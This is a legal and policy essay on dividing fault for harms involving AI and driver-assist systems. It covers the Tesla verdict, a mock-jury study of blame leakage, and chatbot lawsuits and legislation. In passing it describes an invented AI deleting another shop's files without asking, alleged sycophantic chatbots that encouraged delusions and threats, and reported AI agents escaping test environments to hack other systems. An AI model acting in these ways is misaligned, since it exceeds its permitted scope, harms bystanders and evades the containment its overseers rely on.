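In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The Chamber, a business lobby supporting Tesla, argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, because McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. It adds that braking for objects outside the lane could make a car stop for nonexistent hazards.

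The Washington Legal Foundation argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough for punitive damages, and notes that the jury found the driver, McGee, primarily responsible. The second point is weaker, since Tesla's 33% share of the fault is relative to McGee's and does not measure how badly Tesla behaved. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has also filed arguments in the appeal. According to Electrek, his arguments overlap with a failed state bill to limit the liability of makers of such driving systems, although his office is pursuing OpenAI under civil and criminal law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce listed the appeal as pending in August.

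The verdict is encouraging for plaintiffs such as the estate of Suzanne Adams, Soelberg's mother. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, and they won against a manufacturer even though the jury mostly blamed its customer. But McGee was careless, whereas Soelberg killed his mother deliberately, so OpenAI has a better argument that his act broke the chain of causation.

### Why the driverless-car experiments disagree

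Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked how people divide blame when a human and a machine share the driving. In their first study, 786 Americans read about cars with a main driver and a second driver who could override the first. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into a pedestrian. In others, the main driver headed for a pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, so both made a mistake. Participants rated each driver from 0 to 100 for blame and for causing the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

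| Story | Human's rating | Machine's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human drives safely, machine swerves into pedestrian | 19.3 | 83.9 |
| Machine drives safely, human swerves into pedestrian | 86.9 | 16.2 |
| Human drives at pedestrian, machine fails to step in | 77.7 | 53.5 |
| Machine drives at pedestrian, human fails to step in | 72.7 | 57.2 |
| Machine drives at pedestrian, second machine fails to step in | – | 67.5 (driving), 68.5 (second) |

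In a study by Awad and colleagues, participants blamed a driver heavily, whether human or machine, when only that driver made a mistake. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human. They also blamed it less than a machine that made the same mistake when the other driver was a machine too. Unlike in two of Joo's studies, the ratings did not have to add up to 100. Participants also rated the human and the machine as equally competent. Awad and colleagues do not settle on a cause, but suggest that people may be unsure what it means to blame a machine.

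Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blamed an automated driver more than a human driver for the same mistake. Their participants, 198 in one study and 317 in another, read several stories about a crash caused by a single driver, either a person or an automated system. They blamed both kinds of driver less when the situation was difficult. Participants also thought the machine was more likely to make a mistake, so they did not blame it more because they had expected it to drive better. Franklin and colleagues think people may demand more of a machine before they let it drive.

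The most likely reason for the disagreement is that Awad's participants could blame a human who had also made a mistake, while Franklin's had only one driver to judge. This is only a partial explanation, because Awad and colleagues' second study also included cars with only one driver. When that driver failed to avoid a pedestrian, participants rated the human at 75.7 and the machine at 75.6, whereas Franklin's results suggest the machine should have scored higher. The stories and samples also differed, and Awad's participants rated the passenger or the manufacturer as well.

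Awad and colleagues worried that jurors would be too lenient with manufacturers when a driver had also made a mistake, and suggested that national safety rules might be needed instead. The Tesla jury put most of the fault on the driver, but its $243 million award against the company was not lenient. A company defending a chatbot would still want jurors to see failures on both sides, because the user persisted and the program did not stop him.

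### How percentages become money

American states use different rules to turn findings of fault into payments. Some rules deal with a victim who was partly at fault, and others with a defendant who cannot pay. The examples in the table assume a loss of $100,000.

| Rule | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative negligence | Deducts the victim's share of fault | A victim 10% at fault can recover $90,000 |
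| Contributory negligence | Bars a victim with any fault | A victim 1% at fault recovers nothing |
| Modified comparative negligence, 50% bar | Bars a victim with half the fault or more | At 49% the victim can recover $51,000; at 50%, nothing |
| Proportionate liability | Makes each defendant pay only its own share | A company 20% at fault pays $20,000, even if the other defendant has no money |
| Joint and several liability | Lets the victim collect everything owed from any defendant at fault | A company 20% at fault may have to pay $100,000 if the victim was blameless |
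| Modified joint and several liability, 51% threshold | Does the same, but only for a defendant with at least 51% of the fault | A company at 51% may have to pay everything; at 50%, it pays $50,000 |

Comparative negligence and proportionate liability adjust the victim's payment gradually. The other four have a threshold where a change of one percentage point can decide whether the victim gets a large payment or none.

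### The mock-jury experiment

Nguyen and colleagues tested how jurors reassign a machine's share of the blame when they have to give that share to someone else. In 2026, they recruited 199 Americans online to judge civil cases as mock jurors. They first taught participants to count an act as fault only if it showed a lack of reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and harm of that kind was foreseeable. Each participant then judged two of four invented cases, in which a victim who had lost $100,000 sued both the person who had used an AI system and the company that had deployed it.

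- **Fake kidnapping.** A fan makes recordings of an influencer pretending to be a kidnap victim, one with AI and the rest with older software. A scammer plays one of them to her husband, who sends the money.
- **Weight-loss plan.** A man with a kidney condition follows a friend's AI-written diet, ignores its warning to see a doctor, and adds a weekly fast that the friend suggested. The fasting puts him in hospital.
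- **Leaked manuscript.** An editor uploads a novelist's unpublished book to an AI system. The company trains the system on it, other users extract long passages, and the publisher cancels the contract.
- **Data loss.** A restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his slow website. It deletes files belonging to a neighbour's shop, which shares the server.

The experiment had three phases. In Phase 1, participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. In Phase 2, the researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the total among the other three. In Phase 3, participants learned two of the payment rules and divided the fault again, while an on-screen calculator showed what each defendant might have to pay.

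Nguyen and colleagues excluded answers from participants who had misread a case. Of the 190 participants with usable answers in both of their cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some fault in at least one. Participants blamed the AI in 97 of the 389 usable judgements, each made by one participant about one case. They blamed it in almost 40% of judgements about the leaked manuscript and 37% of those about the data loss, but in under 10% of those about the weight-loss plan, in which the AI had given a sensible warning.

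Participants who blamed the AI disagreed about the company's role in what it did. One gave the AI 65% of the blame for deleting the shop's files "without checking with anyone first" and saw no separate fault in the company, which "wasn't directly involved". Another gave it 35% for the same deletion but wrote that it could do this only if "the parameters from the deployer allow it to". The second view would help the shop much more in a claim against the company, because it connects the deletion to the company's settings.

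### Two measures of blame leakage

Blame leakage occurs when blame first given to an AI system shifts to its user or the victim rather than to the company that deployed it. Nguyen and colleagues measured it against two assumptions about where the blame would have gone without leakage.

The absolute measure assumes that the deployer should take over the AI's whole share. Let V₁, D₁, U₁ and A be the percentages that a participant gave the victim, deployer, user and AI in Phase 1, and V₂, D₂ and U₂ the percentages in Phase 2. Then:

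Absolute leakage = (V₂ − V₁) + (U₂ − U₁) = A − (D₂ − D₁)

The formula adds the increases in the victim's and the user's shares. Because the percentages always total 100, this sum equals the part of the AI's share that the deployer did not take.

The proportional measure assumes instead that the AI's share should be spread over the other three in proportion to the fault they already had. Multiplying each Phase 1 share by 100/(100 − A) makes the three add up to 100 again. Leakage is whatever the victim and the user have above those rescaled shares:

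Proportional leakage = [V₂ − 100V₁/(100 − A)] + [U₂ − 100U₁/(100 − A)]

To exclude small differences, the researchers counted a record as leaking only if the victim's or the user's share exceeded the expected share by more than one percentage point or a tenth of the AI's original share, whichever was larger.

| Who received the leaked blame | Absolute measure (97 records) | Proportional measure (95 records) |
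|---|---|---|
| Victim only | 23 | 10 |
| User only | 31 | 13 |
| Both | 17 | 3 |
| Total | 71 (73%) | 26 (27%) |

The proportional measure leaves out two records in which the AI had all the fault, because there was nothing to rescale.

In Phase 1, three participants each assigned 10% of the fault for the leaked manuscript to the novelist, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. Their answers differed in Phase 2. The table shows how much of a $100,000 loss the novelist could recover under comparative negligence and proportionate liability.

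| Phase 2 shares (victim, deployer, user) | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage | Recovery if both defendants can pay | Recovery if the user has no money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 55, 35 | 0 | −7.9 | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| 12, 47, 41 | 8 | 0.1 | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| 25, 30, 45 | 25 | 17.1 | $75,000 | $30,000 |

The participant who chose 10, 55 and 35 moved all 15 of the AI's points to the company. The one who chose 12, 47 and 41 kept the original proportions, apart from rounding, so that answer counts as a leak by the absolute measure but not by the proportional one. The participant who chose 25, 30 and 45 gave the company ten points less than before. Removing the AI therefore left the company better off, and the novelist $15,000 worse off than under the first answer. Under contributory negligence, the novelist would recover nothing with any of the three answers, because each participant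 put some fault on the novelist for emailing friends an ordinary copy of the book.

The 73% figure is persuasive only to someone who already thinks the deployer should answer for everything the AI does. Employers answer for their staff this way. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a 2021 Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two, and the 64% total put the employer over the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. Nguyen and colleagues do not commit to treating AI systems the same way.

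When one of several wrongdoers cannot pay, American courts more often rescale the remaining parties' shares proportionally. In a 1983 California case, the court raised those shares from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%. But a bankrupt wrongdoer with no ties to the others is a poor comparison for an AI system that one of them built and put on the market. The 27% figure is safer evidence of leakage, because those participants assigned the victim or the user more fault than either approach would justify.

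Neither figure proves that removing the AI caused the change. Some people might have changed their minds anyway, and the experiment had no comparison group that divided the fault a second time with the AI still available. The researchers did show participants their earlier answers, which makes accidental changes less likely.

In all four cases the victim and the user were different people. In a chatbot suicide they are the same person, so leakage to either one reduces what the family can recover. If a jury added the victim's and user's shares from the manuscript example, the dead user would have 45%, 53% or 70% of the fault, and the family could recover $55,000, $47,000 or $30,000. In a state with a 50% bar, the family would get nothing at 53% or 70%. Real jurors would not add two people's shares, and they might assign less fault to a dead teenager than to a careless editor.

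### Perceived minds and payment thresholds

Participants who saw more of a mind in AI were hardly more likely to blame it. At the end of the study, Nguyen and colleagues asked them to what extent the AI systems they used in daily life could plan and control themselves (agency) and feel pain or pleasure (experience). The correlation with the fault they assigned to the AI was 0.12 for agency and 0.11 for experience, and both results were compatible with no relationship.

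The questions were about products such as ChatGPT, not the systems in the stories, and two-thirds of participants rated AI's capacity for both pain and pleasure at zero. A grieving parent who has read a chatbot's declarations of love might answer differently. Still, the result suggests that jurors can blame a machine without believing it has much of a mind, so a company lawyer who proves that ChatGPT has no feelings may not change whom they blame.

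Few participants adjusted their findings after learning the thresholds for compensation, although the researchers had also expected some to do so. A sympathetic juror might, for example, lower a victim's share of fault from 50% to 49% so that the victim would be paid. Among participants who had learned about a rule with a threshold, the finding crossed it in 10 of 258 records, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that had learned only the gradual rules. None of the four rules had a clear effect by itself. Together, they raised the proportion of findings on the side of the threshold that favoured the victim by 3.9 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 7.6.

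Participants who moved a share of fault across a threshold did not mention the money. In the manuscript case, one raised the company's share from 10% to exactly 51%, explaining that the company might have assured the editor his data was safe. The story did not say this. In the data-loss case, another cut the victim's share from 50% to 49%, which raised his possible recovery from nothing to $51,000, and repeated the previous explanation almost word for word. Not every change favoured the victim, as one participant raised the shop owner's share from 33% to 50%, which left him with nothing.

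### The proposed remedy

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability as a narrow exception to the usual rules. When two or more parties unintentionally cause an injury by deploying or using generative AI without reasonable care, the victim could recover everything owed from any one of them. Nevada and Oregon already keep this rule for some kinds of pollution. In the manuscript example, the novelist could collect $75,000 from the company even if the jury had assigned the company only 30% of the fault and the editor had no money.

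The proposal corrects leakage to the user because the company can no longer point to a user who cannot pay. The researchers acknowledge that it does not correct leakage to the victim, because the law still deducts the victim's own share first. In 23 of the 97 records, the blame leaked only to the victim. The proposal also cannot help if jurors find the company was not at fault.

More seriously, the exception does not cover most of the chatbot deaths. In a suicide case, the user is the victim and there may be only one defendant, so there is nobody else's share for the company to cover. The exception could help a family that sued several companies, as Megan Garcia did. The proposal covers only unintentional acts, so it excludes intentional killings such as Soelberg's. It better fits cases like the researchers' own stories, where one person's careless use of AI costs another person money.

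Companies would object that under joint and several liability, a deployer with 1% of the fault could have to pay the share of a user with 99%. Under that rule, Tesla might have owed all of the roughly $129 million in compensation, minus any credit for what McGee had already paid. Nguyen and colleagues accept that the rule could slow smaller AI companies down, but think it would give all AI companies more reason to prevent harm and buy insurance.

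They also argue that jurors would not abuse the rule by assigning a little fault to an innocent, wealthy company. The experiment offers only limited support for this. The estimated effect of joint and several liability was 0.6 percentage points, but the data were compatible with an increase of up to 7.5 points. Participants could see their earlier answers, which probably encouraged them to be consistent. The stories also did not say which defendant was rich, whereas jurors in a case against OpenAI would already know that the company was.

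### How far online jurors resemble real ones

All the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, had completed between 100 and 1,000 studies on the recruitment site with an approval rate of at least 99%, and had to pass a test of arithmetic and reading comprehension. Of the 312 people who opened the survey, 94 gave up, as many real jurors would have. If so many careful readers blamed the AI after learning a legal definition of fault, a group screened less strictly might do so more often, but the experiment did not test that.

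The participants read a paragraph about each case, with one-line statements of what each party could and should have done, and finished everything in about 48 minutes. The researchers paid a small bonus for the most persuasive explanations, but the participants worked alone, without other jurors to argue with them.

The losses were all financial or medical, and nobody died. The company, Z Inc., was fictional and had no executives, internal warnings or public reputation. In a real trial, the Raines' lawyers would spend days on what OpenAI's staff knew, and OpenAI's lawyers would spend as long on Adam's history and choices. Jurors would probably have much stronger feelings about both OpenAI and Adam before they assigned any percentages of fault.

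## How the choice of culprit shapes settlements, court orders and laws

Long before a jury divides the fault in a dispute over a chatbot, companies may settle, judges may issue emergency orders, and legislators may write rules for products that no court has examined. The remedy people ask for depends largely on whom they blame. Those who see a chatbot as a predator want to keep it away from children, while those who see it as a defective product want the company to repair it and pay for the damage.

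| Culprit | Remedy | What its supporters have to show |
|---|---|---|
| A predator | Age limits and bans | Chatbots of this kind are too dangerous for children |
| A defective product | Damages and redesign | A defect caused the harm |
| A careless company | Duties to test, warn and report | The company could foresee the danger and reduce it |
| A deceptive seller | Financial penalties | The company misled its customers |
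| A dangerous user | A blocked account | The user is likely to hurt someone |
| An uncontrolled agent | Injunctions and licensing | The company cannot reliably control its system |

Every remedy in the table applies to a company or its customer. Even a ban on "predatory" chatbots works by restricting whom companies may serve. Blaming different culprits can also lead to the same remedy. Megan Garcia's lawyers listed an adults-only app among the safer designs available to Character.AI, so her defect claim supported the same age limit as her talk of predators.

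### A settlement without a finding of fault

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's lawsuit. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the two sides 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. The companies also agreed to settle parents' lawsuits in Colorado, New York and Texas. The parties did not publish the terms, so outsiders do not know how much the families received or whether Character.AI promised to change its app.

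Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial and the wish to keep internal records private, so the agreement is poor evidence of who was to blame. It is better evidence about the role of intent, because Judge Conway had dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress eight months earlier, and most of the remaining claims required no proof that anyone meant to harm Sewell Setzer. Garcia had told senators that chatbots groomed her son, but the companies mainly settled claims of product liability and negligence. Her account may still have increased the settlement amount. A company that expects jurors to read the chatbot's last messages to Sewell has a reason to settle under any legal theory.

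John McGinnis, a law professor quoted in JURIST, opposes strict liability in such cases. He argues that a death is visible while many benefits of AI are not, so courts that make companies pay even when they are not at fault may discourage systems that do more good than harm. This is a serious objection to holding a company liable for every injury connected with its chatbot. It is weaker against a claim of defective design, because the family must prove a defect and often show that a safer design was feasible. A company could check users' ages, for instance, without depriving adults of the product.

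### What companies changed after lawsuits

Before the settlement, Character.AI introduced parental controls and then stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, the month after the Raines sued.

Neither sequence proves that a lawsuit caused the change. When Character.AI announced its age limit in October 2025, several families were suing it, senators had just heard from three parents, and Senator Josh Hawley was introducing a bill to require a similar limit. Any of these could have persuaded the company. A lawsuit is not always necessary, either. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic April 2025 update within three days under pressure from users.

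American rules of evidence encourage companies to make such changes. In federal court, a plaintiff generally cannot use a later safety measure to prove that the company was negligent or that its product was defective. She can use it to show that the measure was feasible if the company denies that it was. Without this rule, a lawyer might advise a company to leave a dangerous feature unchanged until after the trial.

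Voluntary changes are also easy to reverse. Meta's settlement with the states lists the changes the company must make, so an attorney general can check whether Meta has complied, but parents have no comparable list for Character.AI.

### Blocking a dangerous user

In April 2026, an anonymous woman sued OpenAI over her ex-boyfriend's use of ChatGPT. Four days later, Judge Harold Kahn of the San Francisco Superior Court ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on May 6, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Kahn also told the company to give her lawyers the man's chat logs. OpenAI had suspended the account the day before she sued, so the order mainly stopped the company from restoring it.

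In her complaint, she blames the program, the man and the company. She alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions, wrote false clinical reports portraying her as abusive, and encouraged him to threaten her with death. She says he sent the reports to her family, friends and colleagues. She also alleges that OpenAI's automated system deactivated his account in August 2025 under the label "Mass Casualty Weapons", and that an employee restored it the next day even though the logs contained the names of people he was targeting.

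Kahn did not have to decide which of these versions was right, because an emergency order is mainly meant to prevent further harm, and locking the account would help whether the man was using ChatGPT or ChatGPT was inflaming him. For damages, however, the alleged decision to restore the account may be the plaintiff's best evidence, because a person made it and her lawyers can ask him why. OpenAI says it suspended the account when it first learned of the situation, but she says she had already sent the company a notice of abuse.

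Blocking an account compensates nobody and leaves the model unchanged for other deluded users. It may not even stop the person. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's account and she opened another. But blocking is quick, and it does not require anyone to condemn the user. In the stalking case, a criminal court had found the man incompetent to stand trial.

### The GUARD Act and the language of grooming

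The GUARD Act, Hawley's bill on AI companions, is the clearest evidence that parents' language has reached legislators. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 on April 30, 2026. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reports that Hawley presented it to the committee as the Senate's response to cases in which chatbots groomed children and drove them to suicide, and that he shared testimonials from families in the room. His office had already called the chatbots "predatory" in *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025).

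Garcia and Doe described grooming at Hawley's hearing in September 2025, and he introduced the bill the next month. eWeek's *Senate Panel Votes 22-0 to Restrict AI Chatbots for Children* also links the parents' testimony to the vote. Hawley gave the children's cases as his reason for the bill, which is stronger evidence of a link than the dates, but it only shows how he argued for it. He also spoke of grooming at the hearing, and he may have wanted a ban before any parent testified.

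The GUARD Act would put duties on companies. *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2026) lists the bill's three main parts. Companies could not offer minors AI companions that simulate relationships or emotional interactions. Every chatbot would have to disclose that it is neither human nor a licensed professional. Companies would also face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicited them to commit self-harm or violence. The press release also mentions children who died or hurt themselves "at the direction of AI chatbots", though no court has found that a chatbot directed such an act.

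Descriptions of the crime differ over who commits it. Hawley's office describes the chatbot as soliciting and the company as punishable. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026), one of the bill's sponsors, refers to companies that "knowingly make available" such companions.

Warner's description would be the easiest for a prosecutor to use. People at a company decide what to release, and a court can ask what they knew at the time. The prosecutor would not have to find a guilty mind behind a particular reply, which is the difficulty in Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI. But if only knowledge counted, a company might choose not to study how its characters talk to children. Hawley's bill, as introduced, also covered reckless disregard of the risk, which would give companies less reason to avoid that research.

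The full Senate had not voted on the GUARD Act by late June, according to ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026). If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and a sponsor would have to reintroduce it.

### The design rule that California dropped

California finished its law sooner. SB 243 was among the first American statutes on companion chatbots and the first with protections tailored to minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. The early papers on the bill describe the chatbot more as a product than as a predator. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), an analysis for an April hearing, explains that these chatbots learn "intimate details and preferences" and that millions of people use them as friends.

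In July 2025 the bill still contained a design rule that would have required operators to take reasonable steps against "engagement-maximizing strategies that manipulate users emotionally", according to the California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025). Garcia blames this pursuit of engagement for the sexual messages her son received. The California Legislature's summary of the September 4 version still mentions "emotional manipulation risks", but the first duty it lists is to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might take it for a human. Operators also had to do more for users they knew were minors. The enacted law contains no general duty to avoid manipulative engagement. A later analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), records that the Assembly's amendments also removed outside audits, exempted some products and delayed the starting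 date.

The Assembly passed the narrower bill 59–1 on September 10, and the governor approved it on October 13, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). The law still requires more than a label. Companies must have a protocol for responding to suicidal users and report annually on the connection between chatbot use and suicidal thoughts, according to the office of Steve Padilla, the state senator who wrote the bill. Injured people can also sue. For a family, this is simpler than claiming negligence per se under the assisted-suicide law, because a missing protocol is itself a breach and the family doesn't have to show that the company acted "deliberately". The family would still have to connect the breach to an injury.

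The timing makes it hard to credit this law simply to the parents. The Raines sued on August 26, 2025, but the bill's September 4 version was weaker than its July version. The parents testified in Washington on September 16, six days after the Assembly had voted. Garcia campaigned for the bill in California, which may have helped it pass, but legislators removed the duty that most closely matched her explanation of what went wrong.

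The duties towards minors also depend on what the operator knows about a user's age. The operator can therefore benefit from not knowing, much as it could under a criminal law that punishes only knowing conduct.

### Laws against blaming the machine

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a civil defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue as a defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The British Columbia tribunal thought Air Canada was making this argument about its chatbot.

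AB 316 prevents a company from blaming the AI for the harm, but it creates no new liability. A family must still prove negligence, a defect or whatever else its claim requires. The company may still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, and blame other people, including the user.

The ban on the defence that "the system did it by itself" may have little practical effect for the same reason. OpenAI's defences in the Raine case, misuse and earlier illness, already concern the user. A lawyer who wanted to stress the model's independence could also argue that no careful engineer could have predicted the reply, which is an argument about foreseeability.

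Some states have gone further and denied AI systems legal personhood. Idaho did so in 2022 and Utah in 2024, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also declare AI systems "nonsentient". For the chatbot cases, these measures mostly confirm existing law. No family has tried to sue ChatGPT itself, and Conway needed only a footnote to say that a chatbot is not a person. The measures matter more as a barrier to new proposals, such as the autonomous corporate entity that Delaware officials have suggested.

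Bans on AI personhood might also obstruct a more limited idea. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from the research institute LawAI, proposes making AI agents "legal actors" with duties but no rights. The aim is to build agents that obey the law, and the duties matter because a court cannot easily say that an agent broke a law that does not apply to it. In separate advice to Congress, LawAI recommends that when a model acts without human oversight, the law should impute liability to a responsible person or company. The two proposals are compatible, since a court could find that the agent acted illegally and hold its owner liable. A broadly worded ban on personhood might prevent the court from finding that the agent broke the law, without making it any easier to hold the owner liable.

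### Making AI a product by statute

Conway treated Character.AI as a product only where Garcia's claims concerned the app's design. A legislature can remove that uncertainty with a definition. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 federal bill, defines a "covered product" as an artificial intelligence system. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the federal attorney general, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could sue developers for defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty. The summary refers to holding companies "accountable for their choices" and doesn't mention predators. Hawley introduced this bill too, with Senator Dick Durbin, so a senator who says that chatbots groom children can also support treating them as defective products.

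Senator Marsha Blackburn's nearly 300-page draft of March 2026 focuses on careless companies instead. According to the lawyer Stone, it would give developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm. That duty is easier for companies to meet than strict liability.

The European Union has chosen the product approach. Its new Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness or intent. Damage includes medically recognised harm to mental health. A judge can order the company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult. Courts deciding whether a product is defective also consider its ability to keep learning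 after it goes on sale, so a model's unpredictability can count against its maker.

The Directive does not apply to older products, so a European family whose child used a chatbot released in 2024 would normally rely on the previous rules, which do not clearly cover software.

Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2026 Colorado law that divides fault between an AI system's developer and its deployer according to what each did wrong. The law covers only discrimination suits over important decisions that an automated system materially influenced, such as a refusal to hire someone, so it would not help the parents of a teenager who died after talking to a chatbot. LawAI instead advises letting the victim collect the full sum from any responsible company.

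### Liability for what nobody intended

The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 shaped legislators' language and led to a new bill. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, and Targeted News Service dates the draft text to December 2. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says that companies' "models break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", and Beyer cites "recent AI incidents" as a reason to act urgently. These statements are direct evidence that the incidents influenced the sponsors. Jacobs describes the models as doing the hacking, but she begins the sentence with companies that write their own rules, and the outline would require those companies to have safety frameworks and report incidents.

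*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. In most of the lawsuits against OpenAI, the company benefits from showing that nobody there intended the result. That would be no defence under this rule, because it applies specifically to unintended actions.

Whom the rule covers depends largely on the term "third parties". If it means anyone other than the developer and the user, the rule could cover a government whose website an agent entered. It might also cover Soelberg's mother, if a court counted ChatGPT's replies to him as actions against her. It would not cover Adam Raine, who was the user.

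Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further in one respect by requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Licensing fits the theory of the uncontrolled agent better than damages do, because courts can award damages only after harm has occurred. The advocacy groups suing Anthropic, OpenAI and three other companies also want a judge to act before harm occurs, by issuing an injunction. Neither bill is law, and Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

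### What bans leave out

New York's legislature has responded to companion chatbots as one would to a predator, by voting to keep children away from them. Its bill S 9051 would forbid companies to offer them to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that the legislature passed the bill unanimously in June, but a bill still has to go to the governor, so the vote alone did not enact the ban that the headline announces.

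ITIF, a think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation of technology, objects that bans cut children off from useful support. It says companions can be tutors, coaches and therapists for minors, and that most young people treat them as tools. It also complains that the GUARD Act gives parents no way to consent, although a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old may differ greatly in maturity.

The first objection has some merit. According to JURIST, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users discuss suicide with it each week, and some of them may have nobody else to talk to. But the estimate covers all ages, and ITIF offers no figures on how many minors companion chatbots have helped. ITIF's point about parents is less persuasive to someone like Doe, who had set parental controls but found out about her son's conversations only months later.

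Deciding which chatbots to ban is also a problem. ITIF describes the GUARD Act's companions as chatbots designed to show empathy, ask personal questions and give emotional support. A narrow reading would cover Character.AI but might miss ChatGPT, which Adam Raine began using for homework. Reading the definition broadly enough to include ChatGPT could also take away the homework help. Civil liberties groups consider the bill's wording too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

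ITIF also expects courts to strike the ban down as a restriction on speech. The Supreme Court struck down California's law on violent video games for that reason in 2011. In 2025, however, it upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check their visitors' ages. A rule against sexual role-play with children resembles the Texas law, while a ban on friendly conversation looks more like California's.

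Other legislators want rules instead of bans. Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted have proposed requiring parental safeguards and prohibiting chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romance with children (News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026)). Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff want chatbot providers to prioritise child safety and privacy, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety, warns against moral panic and favours parental controls and narrower safeguards.

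The House and Senate disagree about whether the law should hold companies responsible for carelessness. In June 2026 the House voted 267 to 117 for a package on children's online safety that left out the duty of care senators consider essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A Senate committee then advanced four bills of its own, covering addictive design and chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

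Critics of personifying language worry that talk of predators distracts legislators from design, but the record is mixed. The GUARD Act's ban depends on a design feature, the simulation of a relationship, and Hawley's support for the AI LEAD Act suggests that legislators can talk about both predators and design. In California, a bill lost its rule on manipulative design even though its supporters seldom used the word "predator" to explain it.

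The worry is more convincing about adults. Treating the chatbot as a predator makes keeping children away from it look like a complete answer. Zane Shamblin was 23, Joe Ceccanti was 48, and Stein-Erik Soelberg was an adult when he killed his mother. An age limit would have left all three with the same model, memory and flattering replies. The GUARD Act would give adults only a reminder that the chatbot is not human and has no professional licence.
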